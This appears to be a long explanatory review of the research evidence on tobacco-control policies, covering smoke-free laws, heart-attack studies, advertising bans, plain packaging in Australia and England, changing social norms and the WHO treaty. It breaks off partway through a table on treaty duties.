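A ban on smoking in bars could harm smokers' children, whom it is least able to protect, if smokers go home to smoke instead. Adda and Cornaglia (2010), in *The Effect of Bans and Taxes on Passive Smoking*, concluded that this was happening in the United States. They used measurements of cotinine in non-smokers and differences in when states restricted smoking. They found that bans increased non-smokers' exposure by moving smokers into private places, while higher taxes reduced it. Their results depended on the kind of place. In an earlier version, *The effect of taxes and bans on passive smoking*, bans had no effect on average, but those in schools and on public transport lowered exposure. Adda repeated the objection in Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *RFBerlin researcher Adda voices doubts on France’s smoking ban in public* in June 2025, when France was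 about to tighten its rules.

Most later evidence suggests the opposite. *Impact of public smoking bans on children's exposure to tobacco smoke* (Nanninga, Lhachimi and Bolte, 2018) combined 15 studies that measured children's exposure at home before and after a smoke-free law. On average, the risk of exposure fell by 28%. It rose in only two studies, one from Hong Kong and one of 118 boys in Spain, and chance could explain the rise in Spain.

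The laws probably did not cause the whole 28% fall. Parents may have been giving up smoking indoors anyway, and almost none of the studies had a comparison group to rule this out. The results also varied widely. Three studies of children aged 10 to 15, from Ireland, Scotland and Wales, agreed closely and together showed a fall of only 4%.

The Spanish survey of workers is a more direct test because smokers reported where they smoked. The share who smoked at home was 61.3% before the law and 61.6% after. In England, Lee and colleagues found less smoking in homes and cars after the law. Among Scottish schoolchildren, average cotinine fell by 39% even though reports of smoking at home did not change, so they were probably breathing less smoke elsewhere.

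Because Adda and Cornaglia compare states with different laws, their method could still detect a ban that slowed an existing decline in smoking at home, which a simple before-and-after study would miss. But if many smokers had started smoking at home instead, exposure there should have risen in countries that banned smoking in all pubs at once, and it rarely did. Bans may shift some smoking into the home in some families, but the shift does not seem large enough to cancel the benefit to non-smokers.

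### The shrinking heart-attack effect

The most dramatic early evidence that the laws protect health came from studies of heart attacks. In 2004 Richard Sargent and colleagues reported that heart-attack admissions at the hospital in Helena, Montana, fell by 40% during the six months when a local law was in force, from an average of 40 in the same months of other years to 24. Because the numbers were so small, the margin of error ran from almost no fall to a fall of nearly 80%. Two small communities in Colorado then reported a fall of 27%.

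When Colorado banned indoor smoking across the state, researchers found no significant effect on heart attacks after adjusting for earlier local laws. Heart attacks there had already been falling steeply for five years, and such a trend can look like the effect of a law. If heart attack admissions are falling by 5% a year anyway, the two years after a law will have about 10% fewer than the two years before, even if the law does nothing. Studies of small towns can also be biased, because a town where admissions happen to plunge is more likely to attract a study than one where they don't change.

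Frazer and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of heart attacks and related emergencies, and 33 found a significant fall after smoke-free laws. Hoffman and Tan cite a pooled estimate of 15% fewer hospital admissions for coronary events. But in at least two studies that found a fall in admissions after a ban, the link with the law was no longer significant once researchers accounted for the existing trend. Other changes can also affect admissions. Denmark, for example, had separately banned trans fats, which are bad for the heart.

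The best evidence that part of the effect is real comes from Scotland, where researchers checked patients' smoking status with cotinine tests. Admissions fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among non-smokers, and non-smokers accounted for two-thirds of the total fall. We would expect this pattern if the law worked mainly by reducing exposure to secondhand smoke. Burch and Shah (2020), in *What are the effects on respiratory and cardiovascular outcomes*, conclude with moderate certainty that comprehensive bans "probably improve" cardiovascular health.

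The benefit is probably much closer to a later estimate for the whole of England than to the one for Helena. In 2010, Michelle Sims and colleagues reported that England's law had reduced emergency heart-attack admissions by 2.4%, after allowing for the existing trend. This meant about 1,200 fewer admissions in the first year, whereas the 40% fall in Helena was a difference of 16 admissions.

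## Do advertising bans and plain packaging work?

A ban on nearly all tobacco advertising probably lowers consumption by several per cent. A ban that covers only one or two media does much less, because companies advertise elsewhere. Plain packaging rules remove logos, colours and brand design from packs and leave the brand name in a standard type. They probably reduce smoking slightly. The best-known estimate, from Australia, is a drop of about half a percentage point, which is near the limit of what researchers could have detected.

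### Why a partial ban can fail

Tobacco companies have long argued that advertising only persuades smokers to switch brands, in which case even a complete ban would not reduce smoking. Supporters of bans reply that advertising also attracts young people to smoking and discourages smokers from quitting.

Even if the supporters are right, banning only television commercials may achieve little. Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues (2007), in *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy*, describe two reasons. First, companies can move the money to magazines, billboards or sponsorship. Second, where people already see a lot of tobacco advertising, each extra advertisement adds little to sales, so removing some has little effect.

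A simple model shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose advertising adds 7 cigarettes to every 100 that people would smoke without it, and that the extra smoking rises with the square root of spending:

extra cigarettes = 7 × √(spending now ÷ spending before the ban)

If television takes 40% of the advertising budget and companies save that money, a television ban cuts the extra cigarettes from 7 to 5.4. If they move half of the money to other media, the extra is 6.3, and if they move all of it, the extra stays at 7. Only a complete ban removes all 7. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that a dollar buys as much persuasion in a magazine as on television. If television advertising is more persuasive, banning it will reduce smoking by more than this.

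Diminishing returns also weaken the industry's favourite evidence, which is that many studies find little connection between year-to-year changes in advertising spending and cigarette sales. Companies already advertise up to the point where another dollar hardly pays, so we can learn little from small changes around that level about what would happen with no advertising.

### The American broadcast ban

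When Congress banned cigarette commercials from television and radio in 1971, its members expected companies to move some of the money to other advertising. According to a history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the Senate's bill let the Federal Trade Commission step in early if companies switched to print so heavily that it amounted to "gross abuse". Companies did switch, and although their total advertising spending fell at first, one study that Quentin and colleagues reviewed found that it rose by 200% between 1970 and 1980. Inflation may account for much of that rise, since American prices roughly doubled over the decade.

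Companies later found other ways to promote cigarettes. Advertising that built a brand's image fell from about three-quarters of their marketing effort in 1978 to less than one-sixth by 1998, according to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health.

The 1971 ban is a poor test of advertising because it also ended the free anti-smoking messages. An early estimate was that the messages lowered smoking far more than commercials raised it, so ending both should have added 436 cigarettes per adult a year, or 11%. By 1973, annual consumption had risen by only about 150 cigarettes per adult. The estimate of the messages' effect was probably too high, although rising prices may have held consumption down.

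Quentin and colleagues found 15 statistical studies of advertising bans. Five found a statistically significant fall in tobacco consumption, seven found a fall that chance could explain, two found a rise that chance could explain, and one found no significant effect. The few estimates of the effect's size ranged from a 3–4% fall in consumption to a 4.9% rise.

Like the early studies of publicity, most of these studies only marked the years when the ban was in force, so their estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Since the mid-1950s, for example, manufacturers had been putting less tobacco in each cigarette, and smokers may have smoked more cigarettes to compensate. That would have raised the number sold before 1970, so slower growth afterwards could look like an effect of the ban.

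*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) is one of the five studies that found a significant fall, yet it reports that advertising had no significant effect on demand either before or after 1971. If that is right, something other than the loss of commercials probably caused the fall. It also found that advertising had made the companies compete harder before the ban. Established companies may therefore have gained from the ban, since a new rival could no longer introduce a brand on television.

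### Complete bans

Finland banned all tobacco advertising in 1977, and one study estimated that consumption was 7% lower as a result. But Finland introduced other tobacco measures at the same time, and the study could not separate their effects from the ban's.

Comparing countries helps with this problem because they adopted different measures at different times. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) found that comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans had little or no effect. The version published a year later covered 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992 and estimated that if all of them had comprehensive bans, total tobacco consumption would fall by 5.4% and cigarette consumption by 7.4%. The model allowed for prices, incomes, unemployment and lasting differences between countries.

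However, Saffer and Chaloupka found this result only when they limited the analysis to 1984–1992. They explained that too few countries had complete bans in the earlier years. That could well make the early estimates imprecise, but the finding is less convincing because it depends on the choice of years. Bans may also work slowly, by changing how a new generation sees smoking, so their effect would appear only in the later years.

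Other comparisons between countries have produced different results. A 1991 study of the same 22 countries put the effect of comprehensive bans at 6.8%, but critics said it left out important influences on smoking. A 1993 study, which treated partial and complete bans alike, found slightly more smoking in countries with bans, though the difference could be due to chance. Hoffman and Tan describe a later study that added 30 developing countries, where limited bans also reduced smoking, though by less than comprehensive ones. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026) cites a study of 66 countries that estimated an 11.7% fall in consumption from comprehensive bans and found no significant effect from partial ones.

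Of the 24 studies in Quentin and colleagues' review, 18 found lower consumption after a ban, and 10 of those falls were statistically significant. Only 3 studies found higher consumption, none of them significantly. This pattern would be surprising if bans did nothing, but 15 of the studies analysed the same American ban, so the 24 results are far from independent. None of the four reviews that Hoffman and Tan examined found a clear reduction in smoking.

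### A newer review with larger estimates

Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, pooled newer studies and reached much more positive conclusions:

| Outcome | Estimate with a ban | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being a smoker | 20% lower | 5% to 32% lower |
| Risk of starting to smoke | 37% lower | 18% to 52% lower |
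| Odds of quitting | 10% higher | 14% lower to 40% higher |

Odds are the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers, so 20% lower odds mean the number of smokers falls by less than 20%. If 25% of people smoke, the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Cutting the odds by 20% gives 0.27, which means 21% of people smoke, about 16% fewer than before.

Even 16% looks too large, because it is more than twice the effect Saffer and Chaloupka found for complete bans, and most of the 16 studies examined partial ones, according to the BMJ Group, which publishes the journal. Most of the studies also had no direct comparison group, so some of the decline would probably have happened without a ban. The effect on prevalence was larger in studies lasting 5 to 10 years than in shorter ones, which could mean that bans act slowly or just that smoking was already declining steadily.

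The finding on young people is also in dispute. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* (Palali and van Ours, 2019) used survey answers from 11 European countries about the age at which people started smoking. It found that higher prices deterred boys but not girls, and that advertising bans and other non-price measures had no effect on either. People may misremember when they started, which would make a real effect harder to detect, but a 37% reduction in starting should be large enough to show up in such data.

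### What Australia changed in 2012

By 2012 Australian law already restricted most tobacco advertising, and the pack was one of the last places where companies could promote a brand. From 1 December that year, shops could sell tobacco only in plain packs. The law also standardised the appearance of cigarettes. According to the Australian Government's *Post-Implementation Review* (2016), it was meant to make tobacco less appealing, make the health warnings more effective, and stop packs from misleading people about the risks. Larger, updated picture warnings became compulsory on the same day.

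Greenhalgh and Scollo (2019) report in *Real-world research on the effects of plain packaging* that after Australia introduced plain packaging, calls to the quitline in New South Wales rose by 78% and stayed high for six months, longer than after picture warnings first appeared in 2006. In 2018, 70% of Australian smokers said they disliked the look of their pack, compared with 8% in the United States, where packs were branded.

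It is harder to tell how much of this response came from the plain packs and how much from the new warnings. Norway and Canada help separate the two effects because they introduced plain packs but kept their old warnings. Smokers there did not start paying more attention to the warnings, whereas smokers in England did when both changed. But plain packs still had some effect on their own, since the share of Canadian smokers who disliked their pack rose from 29% to 45%.

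### Half a percentage point

Smokers may dislike plain packs without quitting. *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking* surveyed experts from Britain, Australasia and North America on how plain packs would affect adult smoking within two years. Their median forecast was a fall of 1 percentage point, and individual forecasts ranged from no change to a fall of 3 points.

The Australian health department commissioned the main estimate of how the new packs and warnings affected smoking, Chipty's (2016) *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure on Smoking*. Chipty used a monthly Roy Morgan survey of about 4,500 people aged 14 and over, which asked whether they smoked. The data covered nearly 790,000 people from January 2001 to September 2015. Chipty modelled who smokes based on age, schooling, income and other characteristics, the main tax rises, and a steady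 long-term trend, and used this model to estimate how many people would have smoked without the new packs and warnings.

Average smoking prevalence fell from 19.4% in the 34 months before the change to 17.2% in the 34 months after it. Without the change, the model predicted 17.77%. The 0.55-point difference is about a quarter of the total fall, or roughly 100,000 people. The margin of error runs from 0.095 to 1.01 points, so the true effect could be very small or about as large as the experts had expected.

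Chipty's estimate covers the packs and warnings together. It also has no comparison country, so it depends on the assumption that smoking would otherwise have kept falling along the same trend. If the decline was already speeding up for some other reason, the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because Australia raised tobacco tax in December 2013 and again in September 2014, and the model estimates a separate effect for each rise. The estimate for the packs therefore depends mostly on the first twelve months, and if their effect grew after that, the estimated tax effects may include that growth.

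If plain packs mainly influence the young, their effect should grow over time. Chipty gives an example in which the packs cut the number of young people who start smoking by 20% and raise the number who quit by 20%. In that example, overall smoking prevalence would fall by only 0.07 percentage points after one year and 0.18 after three.

Even a fall this small could justify the law. The government's review estimated the cost to the industry at 74 million Australian dollars, and the value of a fall of just 0.07 points, spread over ten years, at 273 million.

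### Studies that found nothing

Papers funded by the tobacco industry used the same survey and reported no fall in smoking after the new packs arrived. Greenhalgh and Scollo, who write for an anti-cancer charity, report that independent researchers in Europe later reanalysed the same data up to 2013 and found that smoking prevalence had fallen significantly after the packaging change. A second reanalysis found the same for children.

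The industry-funded papers' failure to find a fall in smoking is weak evidence that there was none, because they had low statistical power, meaning that they had little chance of detecting a realistic effect. Their data covered only about a year of plain packs. Power was lowest for children. People aged 14 to 24 made up about 18% of the survey's sample, so the survey probably reached only about 300 people aged 14 to 17 a month, or 3,500 in a year. If 6% of them smoked, the rate would have had to fall by about 1.1 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with a perfect prediction of the earlier trend. Plain packs would have had to eliminate nearly a fifth of teenage smoking in their first year.

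Low power is also a reason to be cautious about the positive reanalyses, because small samples can produce an apparent fall by chance. Wayne Hall, an addiction researcher quoted in Scimex's *Australia's plain tobacco packaging didn't reduce number of smokers*, pointed out that the earlier evaluations came from either advocates of plain packaging or researchers with industry funding, and both groups' findings matched their positions on the policy.

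### The comparison with New Zealand

New Zealand did not introduce plain packs until 2018, so it could serve as a comparison for Australia. *The effectiveness of plain packaging in discouraging tobacco consumption in Australia* (Underwood, Sun and Welters, 2020) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the two countries, with data from five years after the Australian law. It found no significant effect on smoking prevalence. Australian households spent less on tobacco, but each smoker consumed more cigarettes.

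Underwood and colleagues attribute this to smokers switching to cheaper brands. Extracts in *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* explain that an expensive brand is harder to justify when every pack looks the same, so buyers pay more attention to price. The researchers therefore recommend combining plain packs with higher taxes or a minimum price.

The main objection concerns New Zealand's own policies. Simon Chapman, who also defends Australia's tobacco tax, noted that New Zealand raised its tobacco tax by 10% every January from 2011 to 2013. Australia had no real increase between the end of April 2010 and December 2013. Underwood and colleagues left taxes out of their model because taxes closely followed the time trend.

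A rough calculation shows that New Zealand's tax rises could have hidden an Australian effect as large as Chipty's estimate for plain packaging. Three rises of 10% increase a tax by 33%. If tax made up 70% of the price and sellers passed on the full increase, cigarettes would cost 23% more. At an elasticity of −0.2, about 4% fewer people would smoke, which would lower a prevalence of 18% by about 0.7 percentage points, more than Chipty's estimate.

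The objection is strongest for the first year. Australia began its own series of 12.5% tax rises in December 2013, and the first three had raised the tax by a total of 42% by September 2015. Over the full five years, the difference in taxes may have been small or even favoured Australia. Chapman is right that the study should have accounted for tax, but that omission does not show that plain packs worked.

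The finding that smokers consumed more is less certain. Ron Borland, a psychologist who had advised the Australian government on plain packaging, objected that the figures came from a survey of household spending, which did not count cigarettes. Greenhalgh and Scollo agree that more smokers bought cheap brands after 2012. But they report that the prices smokers paid went up, which makes it less likely that smoking became cheaper overall.

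### England

Britain introduced plain packs between May 2016 and May 2017. The new rules also required larger health warnings and banned packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes, which raised the minimum a young person had to spend. Cigarette prices also rose during the transition, according to *Changes in roll-your-own tobacco and cigarette sales volume and prices*. The British evidence therefore cannot isolate the effect of plain packs either.

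Buss, Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption*, analysed interviews with 257,929 people in England, including about 37,000 aged 16 to 24. Smoking in the younger group appeared to drop by 3.1 percentage points when the packaging rules began. After adjusting for taxes, publicity, e-cigarettes and the use of quitting aids, they estimated a drop of 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because some smokers may have turned to quitting aids in response to the new packs. Buss and colleagues also found no sign that larger packs made smokers smoke more.

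An earlier English study did find a sudden fall in smoking, but it came at the start of the transition year, and most shops switched to plain packs only between January and April 2017. The researchers suggested that smokers had responded to the announcement. That is possible, but a fall before most smokers had seen the new packs could easily have another cause.

The margins of error show how large an effect each study could detect:

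smallest fall with an 80% chance of detection ≈ 0.7 × width of the margin of error

| Study | People | Estimated fall | Margin of error | Smallest fall it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipty, Australia | Aged 14 and over | 0.55 points | 0.095 to 1.01 | 0.65 points |
| Buss and colleagues, England | Aged 16 to 24 | 1.0 point | −1.9 to 3.9 | 4.1 points |

The English study could rule out a large fall in youth smoking but would usually miss a fall of 1 or 2 percentage points. Even Chipty's much larger survey would miss a true effect of 0.55 points about one time in three. To reliably detect the 0.18-point fall in Chipty's example about young people, the same method would need more than 10 million interviews, equivalent to over half of all Australians aged 14 and over.

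## Did customs change before the laws or because of them?

Customs changed first, and then laws pushed them further. Many Americans had turned against smoking around other people by the 1980s, before most places had strong smoke-free laws. Complete bans, especially in bars, often went further than most people wanted, but where researchers have tracked opinion closely, support for the ban usually grew afterwards.

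Denormalization is the shift away from seeing smoking as normal and acceptable. The U.S. Surgeon General considers changes in social acceptability a major reason smoking rose before the 1960s and has fallen since.

### How to measure a custom

One good measure of custom is whether people allow smoking at home, since smoke-free laws rarely cover private homes. *Prevalence of Smokefree Home Rules* (King, Patel and Babb, 2014) counted an American household as smoke-free only if every adult interviewed said smoking was never allowed anywhere inside.

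| Households with a smoke-free rule | 1992–93 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 43.0% | 83.0% |
| No adult smoker | 56.7% | 91.4% |
| At least one adult smoker | 9.6% | 46.1% |
| At least one adult smoker, California | 19.0% | 67.9% |
| At least one adult smoker, Kentucky | 3.6% | 29.3% |

Only a small part of this rise came from having fewer smokers. The figures imply that the share of households with a smoker fell from about 29% to 19%. If households with and without smokers had each stayed as likely to have a rule as they were in 1992–93, that drop would have raised the overall share with a rule from 43% to only 48%.

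Opinion polls go back further, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When one American poll in 1987 offered a choice between a total ban on smoking in public places, separate sections and no regulation, 23% chose the ban. Another poll that year asked only whether people favoured a complete ban, and 55% did. Only polls that repeat the same question can therefore show trends.

Researchers also ask people what they think others believe. In 2011 and 2013, *Norwegian Monitor*, a national survey, measured how many people thought the public looked down on smokers.

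### Which came first?

Customs may shift first and make laws possible, as Graham argued in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010). Or laws may come first and change customs by changing where people see smoking. Opinion and policy may also both respond to some other change, a possibility Saglie describes in *Attitude Change and Policy Decisions* (1996), a study of Norwegian alcohol policy. For smoking, that change could be news about health or the falling number of smokers.

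We can partly separate these explanations by timing. If customs drove the laws, disapproval of smoking should have grown before the bans. If the laws drove customs, disapproval should have grown fastest just after a ban, and most in the places where the ban changed the most. If something else drove both, customs should also have changed where no ban passed.

### Disapproval before the bans

The non-smokers' rights movement set out to change customs. In 1971 Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP) in Maryland, and Jesse Steinfeld, then Surgeon General, called for a bill of rights for non-smokers. Health charities took up the cause. According to SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions*, the Tobacco Institute wrote in a paper that these campaigns had "greatly changed public attitudes" between 1972 and 1977. The institute may have exaggerated the threat to impress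 the tobacco companies that funded it, but federal surveys found a similar change. The share of adults who wanted smoking allowed in fewer places was 52% in 1964 and 1966, 57% in 1970 and 70% in 1975. Even among smokers, it rose from 42% in 1970 to 51% in 1975.

That was early, since Minnesota's law, the first state law to require separate smoking areas in public places, took effect only in 1975, according to The Spokesman-Review. The survey question also understates the shift, because it asked about allowing smoking in fewer places "than now", and by 1975 people could already smoke in fewer places than in 1964.

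Manners seem to have changed too. In a 1978 poll, only 4% of smokers said that if they wanted a cigarette indoors with other people, they would simply not smoke. In 1987, 31% of smokers told the National Health Interview Survey that they would refrain in a public place. The questions differed, so the real change may have been smaller. But by 1987, 80% of adults thought people should not smoke in indoor public places where it might disturb others.

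Few non-smokers were willing to enforce this view themselves. In the 1987 survey, fewer than 5% would have asked a smoker in public to stop. In the model in *Smoking and Social Interaction*, social norms keep non-smokers from objecting, and they stay with the smoker even when the smoke bothers them more than the company is worth to them. A ban can help because non-smokers can then leave the request to a sign or a manager. This reluctance to object may explain why so much indoor smoking continued even though most people disapproved of it.

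California tried to change customs and laws together. In 1988 its voters approved an extra cigarette tax of 25 cents a pack, and from 1989 part of the money paid for a state tobacco control programme. The programme focused more on where people should smoke than on persuading individual smokers to quit. According to the trade magazine RT, the programme's media campaigns and work with bar owners and staff prepared the way for the world's first smoke-free bar law in the late 1990s.

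The figures on home smoking rules fit that account but don't establish it. The share of smokers' homes with smoke-free rules rose by 49 percentage points in California between the two surveys, compared with 37 nationally, but it rose by more than 52 points in both Oregon and Washington. Utah, where the dominant Mormon church forbids tobacco, had a higher share of smoke-free homes than California in both surveys.

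### Opinion after the bans

Smoking bans in bars went beyond what most Americans wanted. Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010) reports that 59% of adults wanted a total ban in restaurants, more than three times the share in 1987. For bars, 43% preferred separate smoking areas and 23% wanted no restrictions, so at most 34% wanted a ban. Yet about half the states already had broad bans that included bars. Support was probably higher in those states than nationally, but it is unlikely that all of them had a majority for a ban in bars.

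The clearest evidence that opinion can follow a law comes from France, which banned smoking in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* surveyed smokers and non-smokers before the ban and twice after it, re-interviewing many of the same people.

| Support for smoke-free bars in France | Before the ban | Late 2008 | Late 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
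| Smokers | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| Non-smokers | 62% | 82% | 88% |

Some of the people counted as smokers in 2012 had quit by then. But even if all of them supported the ban, roughly 73% of those still smoking must have supported it too. The survey had no comparison country, and support may already have been growing. Still, support among smokers rose 32 points in under two years, much faster than American opinion about smoking in restaurants, which took 23 years to move about 42 points.

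Saglie gives a reason to expect this. People dislike losing what they have more than they value gaining something equally good, so they tend to prefer what they are used to. Smokers may see a ban as a loss before it takes effect, but a few years later smoke-free bars are normal, and allowing smoking again would feel like a loss.

Support also tends to rise most where a ban changes most. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* reports that, after a new law in the city, support for a total ban at work rose from 59% to 81% among hotel staff, whose workplaces had previously had no smoking rules. Among hospital staff it stayed at about 90%, though it had less room to rise there.

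Public support for a smoking ban does not always rise after the ban takes effect. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* found 12 studies that measured support before and after a ban. Support rose significantly in six and did not change significantly in the rest. Only one study had a comparison group, and it found a rise. In the United States, support for a ban in all public places stayed near 39% from 2001 to 2007, then reached 59% in 2011, according to Gallup's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Supports Public Smoking Ban*. Gallup later suggested that people who were happy with smoke-free restaurants might still object to a ban that could include pavements.

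A law can even turn people against its aim. In 1919 most Norwegian voters supported prohibiting alcohol. Seven years later, after smuggling and home distilling had spread, most voted against it. The early American bans on cigarettes failed too. Smoke-free laws had an advantage because many people already disliked the smoke, and smokers could obey by walking outside.

### How a law could tip a custom

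*On Social Norms* (Nyborg and Rege, 2003) explains how a law might change behaviour even in places it doesn't cover. In the paper's model, smokers who avoid smoking around others gain approval but are somewhat inconvenienced, and non-smokers object more strongly to smoke when they are less used to it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that going outside to smoke has an inconvenience cost of 4, while lighting up indoors has a social cost:

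social cost of lighting up = 10 × (1 − share of indoor places where people smoke)

The social cost is 0 when all smokers smoke indoors, so nobody goes outside, and 10 when none do, so every smoker goes outside. Both states are stable, because one smoker who behaves differently hardly changes what non-smokers are used to. The tipping point is where 60% of smokers smoke indoors, because the social cost is then 4, the same as the inconvenience of going outside.

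Now suppose the government bans smoking in half of all indoor places, including workplaces and cafés. At first, smokers carry on in the other half, mostly homes, but the social cost there has risen to 5, so they start going outside at friends' homes too. As indoor smoking disappears, the social cost rises to 10. If the government then repeals the law, smokers still go outside.

A ban covering only 30% of places would raise the cost to 3, which is too little to change the custom elsewhere. But if health news had already made people object more strongly, so that the 10 in the formula was 14, the same ban would raise the cost to 4.2, which is enough to change it. Earlier changes in opinion can therefore determine whether a modest law changes a custom.

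Real customs probably change less abruptly, because some smokers mind going outside much more than others. *The Evolution of considerate smoking behavior* (2000) presents an earlier version of the model, in which every smoker becomes considerate after the law. In the 2003 version, only a large share do. Both papers report that norms in Norway changed after the country tightened its smoking law in 1988. That fits the model, but health news could also have changed the norms.

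Evidence for the prediction from private homes is mixed. The share of French smokers with a smoke-free home rose from 23% before the bans to 37% nearly six years later, or about 2.4 points a year. Among American smokers' homes, the smoke-free share rose by an average of about 2 points a year over 18 years, with no single national ban. In the earlier survey of Spanish workers, the share who smoked at home did not fall after the law.

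Smaller changes in the law give no clearer answer. Maine's ban on smoking in cars with children took effect in September 2008. According to *Prevalence of Smoke-Free Car and Home Rules in Maine*, the share of adults with a smoke-free home rose from 79.9% in 2007 to 83.0% in 2008, but did not rise further in the next two years. Much of the rise probably came before the ban, since it took effect so late in the year.

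Rules against smoking at home also became more common in every American state, although 24 states still had no comprehensive smoke-free law in April 2014. Local laws covered parts of some of those states, but an increase in every state suggests that laws were not the only cause. A gradual change in attitudes, which laws then reinforced, explains the increase more easily than a sudden tipping point does.

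### Does quitting spread between people?

If one person's smoking makes others more likely to smoke, each person who quits should help others to quit. Christakis and Fowler (2008), in *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network*, looked for this effect among 12,067 people connected with a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. The heart study's records from 1971 to 2003 showed whether participants smoked, where they worked, and who their relatives and friends were.

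Smokers were clustered. A smoker's direct contacts were 61% more likely to smoke than if smoking were scattered at random through the same network. The figure was 29% for contacts of contacts and 11% one step further out. As smoking declined, the remaining clusters stayed about the same size, which suggests that whole groups quit at around the same time.

Christakis and Fowler then estimated how much less likely a person was to smoke if someone close to them quit:

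| Who quit | Fall in the person's chance of smoking | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 67% | 59% to 73% |
| Friend the person had named | 36% | 12% to 55% |
| Co-worker in a small firm | 34% | 5% to 56% |
| Brother or sister | 25% | 14% to 35% |

Similar smoking habits among friends don't prove that friends influence each other. Smokers may choose friends who smoke, and two friends may quit for the same reason, such as a tax rise. *The analysis of social network data* (O'Malley, 2012) discusses how hard it is to account for such common causes.

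Christakis and Fowler adjusted for whether both people had smoked at the previous examination, which deals with part of the problem. They also found no effect between next-door neighbours, who face the same local prices and advertising. When A named B as a friend but B did not name A, B's quitting seemed to affect A, while A's had no clear effect on B. A shared cause should affect both equally, but the margins of error for the two directions overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. Their method also cannot rule out that two friends were already becoming more willing to quit.

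Cutler and Glaeser (2010), in *Social Interactions and Smoking*, used a better test of whether spouses influence each other's smoking. A smoking ban at a husband's workplace makes him less likely to smoke but does not apply to his wife. If she also becomes less likely to smoke, his influence is a plausible reason. They estimated that having a spouse who smokes raises a person's chance of smoking by 40 percentage points. A workplace ban lowered the worker's chance by about 4 points, so it would lower the spouse's by 40% of that, or about 1.6 points.

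That estimate is probably too high. A simple comparison of couples gave 21 points, which should already overstate the influence because smokers tend to marry smokers. The better method should have lowered that figure, but nearly doubled it. A comment published with *Social Interactions and Smoking* suggests that non-smokers may be more likely to marry people who work under a ban, which would bias the result. Cutler and Glaeser were not confident that the answer was 40 points rather than 20. When they applied the same method to people of similar age and schooling in the same city, they found almost no influence, though the margin of error was very wide.

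### How large is the social multiplier?

If smokers influence one another, a measure that covers a whole city should have a larger effect per person than one that covers a single worker. Economists call the ratio a social multiplier:

total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is how many percentage points a person's chance of smoking falls when smoking among their peers falls by 1 point. If b is 0.5, a measure that directly cuts smoking by 1 point cuts it by 2 points in total, because each fall leads to another half as large. Cutler and Glaeser estimated this multiplier by comparing workplace bans among individuals, cities and states in 2001.

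| Comparison | Fall in smoking when 10% more people work under a ban | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Between individuals | 0.6 points | 1 |
| Between metropolitan areas | 2.6 points | 4 |
| Between states | 7.1 points | 12 |

The state multiplier of 12 is very unlikely to be right. Between 1992–93 and 2002, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who worked under a ban rose from 35% to 45%, while smoking fell by 5 percentage points. With a multiplier of 12, the bans would account for more than the entire fall, even though cigarette prices also rose. An effect that large should also have been obvious in the studies of state smoke-free laws, but most of them found no change in the trend.

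The likely reason is that states where people dislike smoking also have more bans. Cutler and Glaeser acknowledge that such differences probably inflate their estimates. The evidence on couples makes a multiplier above 1 plausible, but these comparisons don't establish its size.

### The smokers who remain

Policies meant to make smoking less normal can harm people who keep smoking. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites*, which analysed the Norwegian survey, considers stigma a likely unintended result of such policies. Most smokers became addicted when young, and in the United States they are now disproportionately poor. Critics can reasonably object that public disapproval adds shame to an addiction, and ashamed smokers may hide their habit from a doctor who could help.

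The Framingham study found signs of this isolation. In 1971 smokers were as central in their circles of friends and family as non-smokers, but by 2000 they were more often at the edge. People tended to smoke before they moved to the edge. The gap between smokers and non-smokers grew most among well-educated people, perhaps because fewer of their friends still smoked.

Defenders of denormalization reply that it protects people who never chose to breathe the smoke and helps smokers quit. They can also argue that a rule about where to smoke need not express contempt for smokers. This is a good defence of smoke-free laws, which most French smokers came to support, but a much weaker one of campaigns that portray smokers as dirty or foolish. In Framingham, friends' quitting had no clear effect on whether people smoked a pack a day or more, so the most addicted smokers may face disapproval that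 does little to help them.

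## Did the WHO treaty speed up the decline?

The WHO's tobacco treaty probably led many countries to ban indoor smoking and put pictures of disease on cigarette packs sooner than they otherwise would have. Whether the treaty made smoking fall faster is much less certain. One large study found no change in the trend in global cigarette consumption after the treaty, and another concluded that the treaty had led to 24 million fewer young smokers. Both could be right, because 24 million fewer young smokers would barely change total consumption.

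### What countries agreed to do

The WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* lists 183 parties as of March 2026, covering more than 90% of the world's population. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it isn't bound by it. Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, has not signed.

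Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, set out the main duties:

| Subject | What a country must do | Deadline after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Use tax and price policies to reduce smoking, with no required rate | None |
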